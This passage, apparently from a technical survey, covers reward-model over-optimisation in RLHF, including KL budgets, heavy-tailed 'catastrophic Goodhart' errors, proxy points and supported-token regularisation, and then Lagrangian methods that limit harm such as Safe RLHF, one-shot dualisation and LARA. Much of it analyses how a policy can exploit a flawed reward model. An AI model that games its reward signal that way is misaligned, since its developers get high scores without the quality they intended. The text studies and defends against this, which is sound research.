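The $e$ in the exponent is the error. If errors under the reference policy are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, and the best $\beta$ gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the earlier bound with $\sigma$ in place of $b$, which helps if typical errors are much smaller than the worst. It still applies beyond 2 nats, but it allows large errors there. At 8 nats, the average error can reach four standard deviations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to bound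 the gain in true reward.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Finding where true approval peaks would normally take many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for a proxy's score, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

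The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-c\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The second formula fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2c)$ and returns to zero at four times the divergence at its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

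The curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a rough guess at the ideal divergence is good enough, though it is safer to guess low than high. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain is 5% below its maximum at half the ideal divergence and 8% below at twice the ideal. For best-of-$n$, the losses are 9% and 17%.

Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty. At a given divergence, adding one raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy moves without improving its direction, and the right distance depends on the proxy.

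The right budget also differs between methods. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

### More data, larger budget

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but no clean law for how much better. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and $M$ comparisons can tell a policy about at most $2M$ responses. The best of that many draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ above average, so no policy can gain more than that, however far it moves. Combining this with the limit from divergence gives

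$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ can't raise the bound, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows $p$ for real text, which means the formula suggests how a budget should grow but not where it should start.

The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. In the part of the proof that constructs a good policy, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Maximising that proxy also maximises expected true reward, so a larger budget never lowers expected true reward, and the gain levels off. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

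To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gold score with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt M$. The fit for $\ln M$ was almost as good, at 0.990. When the labels were noisy, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963. In that case $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, while $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better for the larger ones.

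The data therefore strongly support slow growth but only weakly support its exact form. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already produced, without using reinforcement learning or human raters.

### When rare errors are enormous

The bounds above need errors with a known maximum or a thin tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{e/\beta}$ under the reference policy is infinite for every $\beta$, so the dual function gives no finite bound.

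The worst case can occur. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. They construct such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above a very high threshold $t$ to roughly $1/t$.

Suppose the reward of a reference response exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$. If the policy produces rewards above 100 once in a hundred responses, instead of once in a million, the average reward rises by about 1.5 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.082 nats. If it instead produces rewards above 10,000 once in 10,000 responses, the average reward rises by the same 1.5, but the divergence is only 0.0017 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same two changes each add about 1 to the average reward and give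 divergences of 0.94 and 1.00 nats, so aiming for rarer rewards does not reduce the divergence.

If the enormous rewards are errors and true quality has a light tail, true quality returns to the reference's level as the divergence shrinks, even though the measured reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and they think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both reward and divergence. A model with a maximum response length has only finitely many responses, so its errors do have a maximum, but this helps little if the maximum is very large.

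Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no maximum, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises true quality without limit. At least one of these conditions must have failed in the 2022 experiment, and they suspect it was independence.

One of their examples illustrates how this can happen. True quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exactly right about responses with a quality above 1 or below −1. For the middling ones, it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, which average zero at every level of quality. The following figures come from keeping only responses that score above a threshold:

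| Lowest score kept | Divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.34 |

At the higher threshold, most of the surviving responses are middling ones whose errors happen to raise their scores. (As the threshold keeps rising, the average tends to 1, the top of the middling range, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state.) Over-optimisation can thus occur within a few nats of the reference even if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and average zero.

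Tests of real reward models give fairly reassuring evidence that their rewards are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the reference that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

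But 16,000 samples provide little information about texts rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy with a budget of 9.7 nats could produce such texts every time. The direct search helps, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse cases.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, limit the rewards instead of the divergence. They consider a reward made of several components, each of which tracks quality only up to some value. They call this value the proxy point. Their most successful method looks for the policy closest to the reference whose average rewards $R_i$ equal their proxy points $\theta_i$:

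$$\min_\pi\;K(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(\pi)=\theta_i\;\text{ for every }i$$

With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each reward, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i r_i}$. This is a Gibbs policy in which the multipliers are the weights of the component rewards, so nobody has to choose those weights by hand. After each batch, the dual step is

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-R_i)$$

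The weight on a reward rises when the reward is below its proxy point and falls when it is above. Because the constraint is an equality, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues generate a batch of replies and estimate a separate advantage for each reward and for staying near the reference. They combine these, giving reward $i$ the weight $\tanh\lambda_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. With $N$ rewards, the term for staying near the reference gets the weight $N-\sum_i\tanh\lambda_i$. They then use PPO to update the policy on the combined advantage, and they update the multipliers as well.

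Their experiment trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how well the wording of the model's reply matched a human reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used the average of six automatic measures of wording and variety in place of human ratings.

They first did ten training runs, each on one reward alone, and fitted a surface to the resulting quality scores. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These values differed from the peaks for each reward alone because the two rewards are correlated.

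Over five random seeds, the method ended with better quality than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and it remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A variant that only required each reward to reach its proxy point did nearly as well, although its intent score kept rising past the threshold. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also checked quality and adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the normal length.

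These results show that the method works when someone can measure quality, but the comparison with a KL budget is less clear. Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten tuning runs too, but used them to choose the weights of the two rewards. Quality peaked at a particular divergence, so a KL target chosen with the same care might have narrowed the gap. They chose the six measures because scores on them eventually got worse as the rewards were optimised, not because the measures resemble human judgment.

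### Staying where the reward model has data

A different group, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), tested the method with neural reward models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on proxy reward models of three sizes and judged it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They used a single reward and set its threshold at the most conservative proxy point from several preliminary runs.

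The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Many policies have the same average proxy reward, and some are much better than others. In theory, minimising divergence singles out one of them, but during training the policy can move among the rest. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, more than under any other method tested.

Dai and colleagues found that tanh made the multiplier react too slowly. Their batches were large, so training had few updates, and the weight stayed high for too long after the constraint was satisfied. The multiplier reacts slowly because the algorithm, as Moskovitz and colleagues print it, multiplies each change in $\lambda$ by the slope of tanh, which is 1 at $\lambda=0$ but only 0.07 at $\lambda=2$, where the weight is 0.96. Dai and colleagues replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1, which lets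 the multiplier leave an extreme value at full speed, but the instability remained.

Their own method has no multiplier for the reward. They train the reward model both to score the responses in its training data and to predict each response's next token. They treat a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001. PPO's value network, which estimates future reward, then learns a fixed, very low value for any text that has just used an unsupported token, and normal values elsewhere. The policy can move far from the reference as long as it uses tokens that the reward model has learned to score.

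In three runs, the proxy matched the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons that involved only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% of those that involved unsupported tokens. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew as ordinary PPO training continued.

The method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and it kept improving at divergences where a KL penalty had already allowed over-optimisation. In a further test judged by GPT-4o, its responses beat the starting model's 61.5% of the time. The win rate for ordinary PPO was 46.8%, down from 50.8% halfway through training. It was 51.8% for taking the lowest score from several reward models, an approach Dai and colleagues attribute to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The test did not include constrained PPO.

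Dai and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy that uses only supported tokens. But a response made entirely of supported tokens can still be unlike anything in the training data. At the threshold of 0.0001, a 200-token response of this kind could have a probability as low as $10^{-800}$. The reward model was also wrong about roughly a quarter of the supported comparisons, and the method does not correct those errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) addresses errors in the reward model by training it to give low scores to a policy that exploits it while still fitting the human comparisons.

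### What a developer has to know beforehand

Each limit controls something measurable, and each needs different information to protect true approval:

| Limit | What it holds down | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | The total change in probabilities | The divergence at which true approval peaks |
| Cap on the reward | The gain from rare, extreme scores | The score above which a higher one means nothing |
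| Proxy points | The average of each reward | The rewards at which true approval peaks |
| Supported tokens | Text unfamiliar to the reward model | The reward model's training data |

The last takes the least work, because the developer already has the data and needs no new ratings, but it protects only against errors on unfamiliar text. A cap on the reward also takes little work and removes heavy tails, but it can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would not learn to avoid very large losses if its reward did not count them.

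Proxy points and a well-chosen KL budget both depend on fresh judgments of quality, so they can catch errors of any kind, at least for policies like those the judges saw. With one reward, setting a KL budget seems the better use of those judgments. Divergence is zero only at the reference, so a small budget keeps the policy near known behaviour, whereas a policy that has changed completely can still earn a modest average reward. With several rewards, the case for proxy points is stronger, because a KL budget doesn't help decide how much weight to give each reward.

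## What changes when a limit on harm is added?

When someone asks a model for help with a crime, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A person comparing the two has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and people weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to compare helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

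Judging helpfulness and harm separately makes it possible to train a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. Policy training can then maximise reward subject to a limit on cost, and that limit has its own multiplier, $\lambda$.

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore also asked the workers to label each response, and to call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime. The cost model learned to rank responses by harm and also to give harmful ones positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The second task treats the cost as log-odds, so a response with a cost of 0 has an even chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −3 has a chance of about 5%. (The ranking task also affects the scale, so these percentages are rough.)

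### The Gibbs policy with harm priced in

Let $C(\pi)$ be the average cost of a policy's responses and $\tau$ the highest average allowed. With $\beta$ fixed in advance, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; R(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le\tau$$

and its Lagrangian is $R(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\tau)$. Reward and cost are both averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of $r-\lambda c$. Apart from the constant $\lambda\tau$, this is the ordinary penalised objective with $r-\lambda c$ in place of $r$, and the earlier derivation carries over:

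$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

Substituting this policy back leaves a dual function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$D(\lambda)=\lambda\tau+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\big]$$

It is convex, with slope $\tau-C(\pi_\lambda)$. When the Gibbs policy is too harmful, the slope is negative and $\lambda$ should rise.

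Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. The harmful response has a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1, and the harmless one has 0 for both. The average harm score is then the probability of the harmful response. At $\beta=1$, the log-odds of that response are $1-\lambda$. Without a limit, its probability is 73%. Limiting the average harm score to 0.25 requires log-odds of −1.10, so $\lambda=2.10$. The policy's average reward of 0.25 minus its divergence of 0.131 is 0.119, which is also the value of the dual function at this $\lambda$. A limit of 0.01 requires $\lambda=5.60$, and no finite $\lambda$ can meet a limit of zero.

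The reference policy always satisfies Slater's condition with a KL budget, but it may not with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the responses from Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai, Pan and colleagues started from, to be harmful. If the reference policy doesn't satisfy the condition, strong duality requires another policy whose average cost is strictly below the threshold. Such a policy exists if the reference at least sometimes gives safe enough responses, because a policy can put nearly all its probability on those. Latham and Moharrami face the same question when they set a minimum level of welfare for a protected group.

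### What β and λ each control

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference, and $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between harm and helpfulness, in units of reward per unit of cost. The KL term also makes $\lambda$ much easier to find. The second derivative of the dual function is

$$D''(\lambda)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big]$$

so, for a given spread of costs, a larger $\beta$ makes the average cost change more gradually with $\lambda$. In the two-response example, the probability of the harmful response is:

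| $\lambda$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51.2% | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 48.8% | 37.8% | 0.7% |

Without a KL term, the best policy always gives the harmful response when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never gives it when $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of these two policies is equally good. The dual function has a corner there, and finding $\lambda=1$ doesn't determine which mixture meets the limit. Any positive $\beta$ removes the corner and gives each $\lambda$ exactly one best policy.

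The right $\lambda$ depends on $\beta$. For a threshold of 0.25 it is 2.10 at $\beta=1$ but 1.11 at $\beta=0.1$, so a value from one project can be badly wrong in another. A fixed $\beta$ also does not cap divergence. In the example, a threshold of 0.01 raises divergence from 0.11 nats, its value with no limit on harm, to 0.64. A developer who wants to limit both harm and divergence can add $\beta\varepsilon$ to the dual function and minimise over $\beta$ and $\lambda$ together.

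### Updating the policy and λ together

Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ while PPO trains the policy. The model answers a batch of prompts, the two scoring models rate the answers, and PPO shifts the policy towards a higher $r-\lambda c$ while penalising divergence. A moving average of the costs then updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(C-\tau)$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive, but $\lambda$ grows slowly when it is small. With the step size of 0.04 used in the later rounds of the experiments and an average cost 5 above the threshold, $\lambda$ takes about 40 updates to reach 0.5 from 0.1, and about 490 from 0.01. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful for a while before $\lambda$ grew large enough to correct it.

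The algorithm also departs from the stated problem in how it treats the KL penalty. To keep updates from growing with $\lambda$, Dai, Pan and colleagues divide $r-\lambda c$ by $1+\lambda$, but they keep the KL term's weight at $\beta/2$. Relative to $r-\lambda c$, the KL coefficient is therefore $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, this coefficient rises from 0.1 at $\lambda=1$ to 0.3 at $\lambda=5$. A rising $\lambda$ thus pushes the policy away from harm more strongly and also holds it closer to the reference.

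The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, each with new responses, new labels and new scoring models. The threshold on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so nothing limited the total drift from Alpaca.

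The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings fitted to human comparisons imply that people would find the final model's answer more helpful than Alpaca's about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80%. Much of this improvement may come from the new data and the search for dangerous prompts, since Alpaca had not been trained on human preferences.

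A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai, Pan and colleagues trained seven models on $r-\nu c$, with $\nu$ fixed at values from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights sacrificed harmlessness and very high ones sacrificed helpfulness. Even the best two weights, 1 and 2, produced less improvement than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. Duality implies that a fixed weight equal to the right $\lambda$ has the same optimum as the constrained problem. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from the course of training, the changing KL coefficient, or gaps in the list of weights, which had nothing between 2 and 5. The advantage isn't evidence that a moving multiplier is needed in principle, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

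### Finding λ before training

The dual function depends only on the reference policy's responses and their scores, so one can estimate the right $\lambda$ without training anything. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score them for helpfulness and harm, and minimise the estimated dual function to find $\lambda$. They then train the model once, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward.

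They state the limit as a margin $b$ by which the average cost must fall below the reference policy's. This is the original limit with $\tau=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-b$, but it has the advantage of not changing when a constant is added to every cost for a prompt. They train with DPO. For each pair of responses, they compute $r-\lambda c$ for both, sample an artificial preference from the Bradley-Terry model, and train on these preferences as if people had supplied them.

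A second version first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness labels and one on the safety labels, instead of training scoring models. It then uses $\beta$ times each model's log-ratio to the reference as the helpfulness or safety score, which follows from inverting the Gibbs formula.

Huang, Li and colleagues tested both versions on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training comparisons and 3,000 test comparisons. The first version used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They found $\lambda$ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, using 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, and the trained models' safety gains were close to those predicted. In GPT-4 Turbo's evaluation, the first version was the safest at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of plain DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF model. The second version did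 slightly worse, probably because it used the log-ratios of two preliminary models as scores, and these were inaccurate.

The close match between predicted and measured safety shows that the calculation works, not that the models became safer by human standards, because the same cost model supplied both figures. (Anyone who sets a step size from the paper's bound on the dual function's curvature should also note a slip. If $G$ is the largest possible size of a cost, the bound should be $G^2/\beta$, not $G/\beta$ as printed.)

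About 600 prompts were enough for a stable $\lambda$, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt the estimate was too high, especially for large margins. This may be because reweighting $n$ sampled responses can represent a divergence of at most $\ln n$ nats, which is 4.9 for 128 responses and 3.0 for 20. If the required policy lies near or beyond that limit, harm looks harder to avoid in the sample than it is, and the calculation raises $\lambda$ in response.

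The Gibbs formula also allows training in two stages. Since

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\Big)\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$$

a developer can train for helpfulness first, then take the result as the reference and train for harmlessness with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. This is the idea of stepwise alignment, a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues. Huang, Li and colleagues object that it sets $\lambda$ conservatively and so may not solve the original problem. The order of the stages makes no difference to the ideal policy, but it can matter for a network that doesn't reach the optimum of the first stage.

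### Measuring harm again after training

A $\lambda$ computed in advance is right for the Gibbs policy, which the trained network only approximates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, correct the multiplier by measuring the network's own responses. They start from the one-shot $\lambda$ and repeat three steps:

1. Train the model on $r-\lambda c$ for one pass through the data.
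2. Generate 64 responses to each of 600 prompts and average their costs.
3. Update the multiplier with $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\,\lambda+\eta\,(C-\tau))$.

The practical method makes as many passes as the one-shot method, so the extra computation comes mainly from the 38,400 responses per update. One pass doesn't bring the model to its optimum for the current $\lambda$, so the practical method falls between Safe RLHF and a full dual search. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already proposed retraining with DPO for each $\lambda$. Huang, Li and colleagues point out that its update doesn't set negative values of $\lambda$ to zero, so $\lambda$ could become negative and training would then favour harm.

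Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same Alpaca model, dataset and scoring models as before, and required safety gains from 3 to 9. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller gains and overshoot the larger ones. Remeasuring brought the results closer to every target and made the models more helpful at the same level of safety. In theory, the remaining error depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy.

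In another experiment they imposed two limits at once. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, required minimum gains in harmlessness and humour, and maximised helpfulness. Across 14 combinations, the trained models generally met both requirements. A few of the results show what each one cost:

| Required gain in harmlessness | Required gain in humour | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
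| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Raising the humour requirement by 0.9 reduced helpfulness by 0.15, or about 0.17 per unit. Between the third and fourth rows, raising the harmlessness requirement by 0.5 reduced helpfulness by 0.42, or about 0.84 per unit, even though the humour requirement fell slightly. These ratios are rough estimates of the two multipliers. The harmlessness multiplier was larger here, though the size of each multiplier depends on the scales of the scoring models.

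### Applying λ without changing the weights

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that doesn't train the model further. LARA finds $\lambda$ from the reference policy's responses, as the one-shot method does, and uses $\lambda$ when the model answers a user. In the simplest version, the model writes 20 responses and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

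They calibrated $\lambda$ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Because the average cost of the Gibbs policy never rises as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search finds the value that meets the threshold. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, different thresholds gave:

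| Threshold on average cost | $\lambda$ | Average cost of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | none |

The chosen responses met every threshold for which a $\lambda$ existed. $\lambda$ rises about tenfold between the thresholds of −4.25 and −4.50, which suggests that the sample contains few safer responses. Chittepu and colleagues call −5.00 infeasible for the base model. No choice among the 20 sampled responses per prompt meets that threshold, but a larger sample or fine-tuning might.

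They also claim that any smaller $\lambda$ would break the limit, which the table doesn't fully support. At a threshold of −3.50, the calibration gives $\lambda=0.066$, although $\lambda=0$ already meets the limit with an average of −3.503. The error is on the safe side, and the deliberately cautious percentile may account for some of it. Another likely cause is that the method always returns the top-scoring response, whereas the Gibbs policy samples responses with weights that depend on $\beta$.

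Separate models scored helpfulness and harm on 1,024 test prompts. Among the methods that did not change the model's weights, choosing among 20 responses gave the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses safety labels, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better than both.

GPT-4o mini's ratings of the chosen responses were less encouraging, since they barely changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge treats helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Their explanation is plausible, but the judge's harmlessness ratings for another decoding method, CD-Q, did rise with $\lambda$. The change in harm from choosing among 20 responses may be too small for the judge to detect, and only human ratings could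 show which explanation is right.

CD-Q applies $\lambda$ one token at a time, using a network trained to predict the scores of the finished response. This makes the calibrated $\lambda$ only a sensible guess, for the same reason that mixing two models token by token is only approximate. Two other token-by-token methods, which score unfinished text less carefully, produced less helpful answers than the untrained reference model did.

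Leaving the weights alone shifts computation from training to use, since the model must now generate 20 responses for every request. This suits a developer who is still choosing a threshold or has few users. With heavy use, training once soon takes less computation overall.

### A new threshold or a new meaning of harm

A developer who stores the reference model's responses and their scores can recompute $\lambda$ for a new threshold or a new $\beta$ without generating any text. LARA requires no further steps, but the one-shot method also requires a new training run with the new $\lambda$. Safe RLHF has to repeat its reinforcement learning.

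Other changes reach further back:

| What changes | What can be kept | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold or $\beta$ | Labels, scoring models, responses and scores | $\lambda$, and training if the method changes the weights |
| The prompts that users send | Labels and scoring models, if still accurate | Responses, scores, $\lambda$ and possibly training |
| The meaning of harm | Responses and helpfulness labels | Harm labels, cost model, harm scores, $\lambda$ and possibly training |

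Recomputing $\lambda$ can't correct an outdated definition of harm. Suppose people come to regard a certain kind of medical advice as dangerous, but the old cost model gives it the same score as harmless advice. Then $\lambda c$ is the same for both, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the dangerous advice less likely relative to the harmless advice. People have to label examples under the new definition. They may not have to label anything new if the definition becomes narrower. If the dataset records a separate label for each of the 14 categories, a developer can drop one and retrain the cost model on the rest.

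Even an unchanged threshold can be hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for their Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, because the Qwen model started with a higher average cost. Basing the threshold on what a model can easily achieve is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but the resulting number doesn't reflect how much harm is acceptable.

### Severe harm within a safe average

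The main objection to all these methods is that they limit only the average cost, so extremely safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 4. The average is −3, which meets the threshold from the later rounds of Safe RLHF. But if the costs are accurate log-odds of harm, each response in the second half is about 98% likely to be harmful. This didn't happen in Safe RLHF, where the final model gave harmful responses only 2.45% of the time, but the limit didn't rule it out.

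Part of the problem comes from averaging log-odds. Converting each cost to a probability of harm before averaging stops a very safe response from offsetting more than one harmful response. The average in the example becomes 49%, far above a limit of, say, 5%. The new limit is still on an average, so the dual method needs no other change. However, the limit counts a mild harm and a catastrophic one equally if the cost model gives both the same probability of harm.

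An average over prompts can also hide where the harm occurs. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a harmful and a harmless response that the reference policy gives equal probability. On prompt A the harmful response has a reward 3 higher than the harmless one, and on prompt B the rewards are equal. With $\beta=1$ and an average limit of 25%, the multiplier is 3.16, and the policy gives the harmful response 46% of the time on A, where it earns more reward, and 4% of the time on B. Limiting harm to 25% on each prompt requires separate multipliers, 4.10 for A and 1.10 for B. Separate limits protect the users who send A but somewhat reduce average helpfulness.

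Dai, Pan and colleagues in fact began with a stricter requirement, that every single response have a cost of at most 0. They replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way of guaranteeing the safety of every possible response. The ideal policy for the stricter requirement is simple:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}&\text{if }c(x,y)\le0\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

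This policy needn't be far from the reference. If half of the reference's responses to a prompt are safe, excluding the rest produces a KL divergence of only $\ln2$, or about 0.69 nats. A trained network can't give the excluded responses a probability of exactly zero, but a filter can. Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness is the Gibbs policy for $r$. If it generates responses until one has a cost of at most 0, the accepted responses follow this formula exactly. The guarantee depends on the cost model. Dai, Pan and colleagues used a unified cost model for evaluation that classified about 86% of test responses correctly, so a filter based on it would let some harmful responses through and block some safe ones. The researchers recommend checks before and after generation in addition to training.

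Chittepu and colleagues describe two replies from their own earlier work. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the limit holds, because a measured average may be low by luck. Suppose the limit is 0 and 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 5. A one-sided 95% upper bound on the true average is 0.16, so the model fails the test. With 10,000 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is −0.02 and the model passes. The test guards against errors from too little data, but when the tested quantity is an average, a model can still pass with a few terrible responses among many safe ones.

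Their other reply, RAD (2026), targets those responses by limiting the whole distribution of costs. It uses stochastic dominance, which in its simplest form requires that the share of responses above any given cost be no larger than in a chosen comparison distribution. In the example with costs of −10 and 4, a comparison distribution with only 1% of its costs above 3 would rule the model out, however safe its other responses were. Each level of cost has its own Lagrange multiplier, and together the multipliers form a penalty that can rise steeply for the worst harms. They are harder to estimate than a single multiplier for the average cost, because severe harms are rare in the reference model's responses and a sample of 20 or even 128 per prompt may contain none.

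## Why can the dual method oscillate or miss the best policy?

The dual method can fail even with accurate reward and cost models. Training updates the policy and the multiplier together, and each can keep overshooting in response to the other instead of converging. A neural network may also be unable to represent the theoretically optimal policy, and sometimes no policy satisfies the constraint.

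### Circling the solution

Take the earlier example in which the harmful response has a reward and a cost of 1 and the harmless one has 0 for both. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful response and $\tau$ the limit on it, and leave out the KL term. The Lagrangian is then

$$p-\lambda(p-\tau)=\tau+s\,m,\qquad s=\tau-p,\quad m=\lambda-1$$

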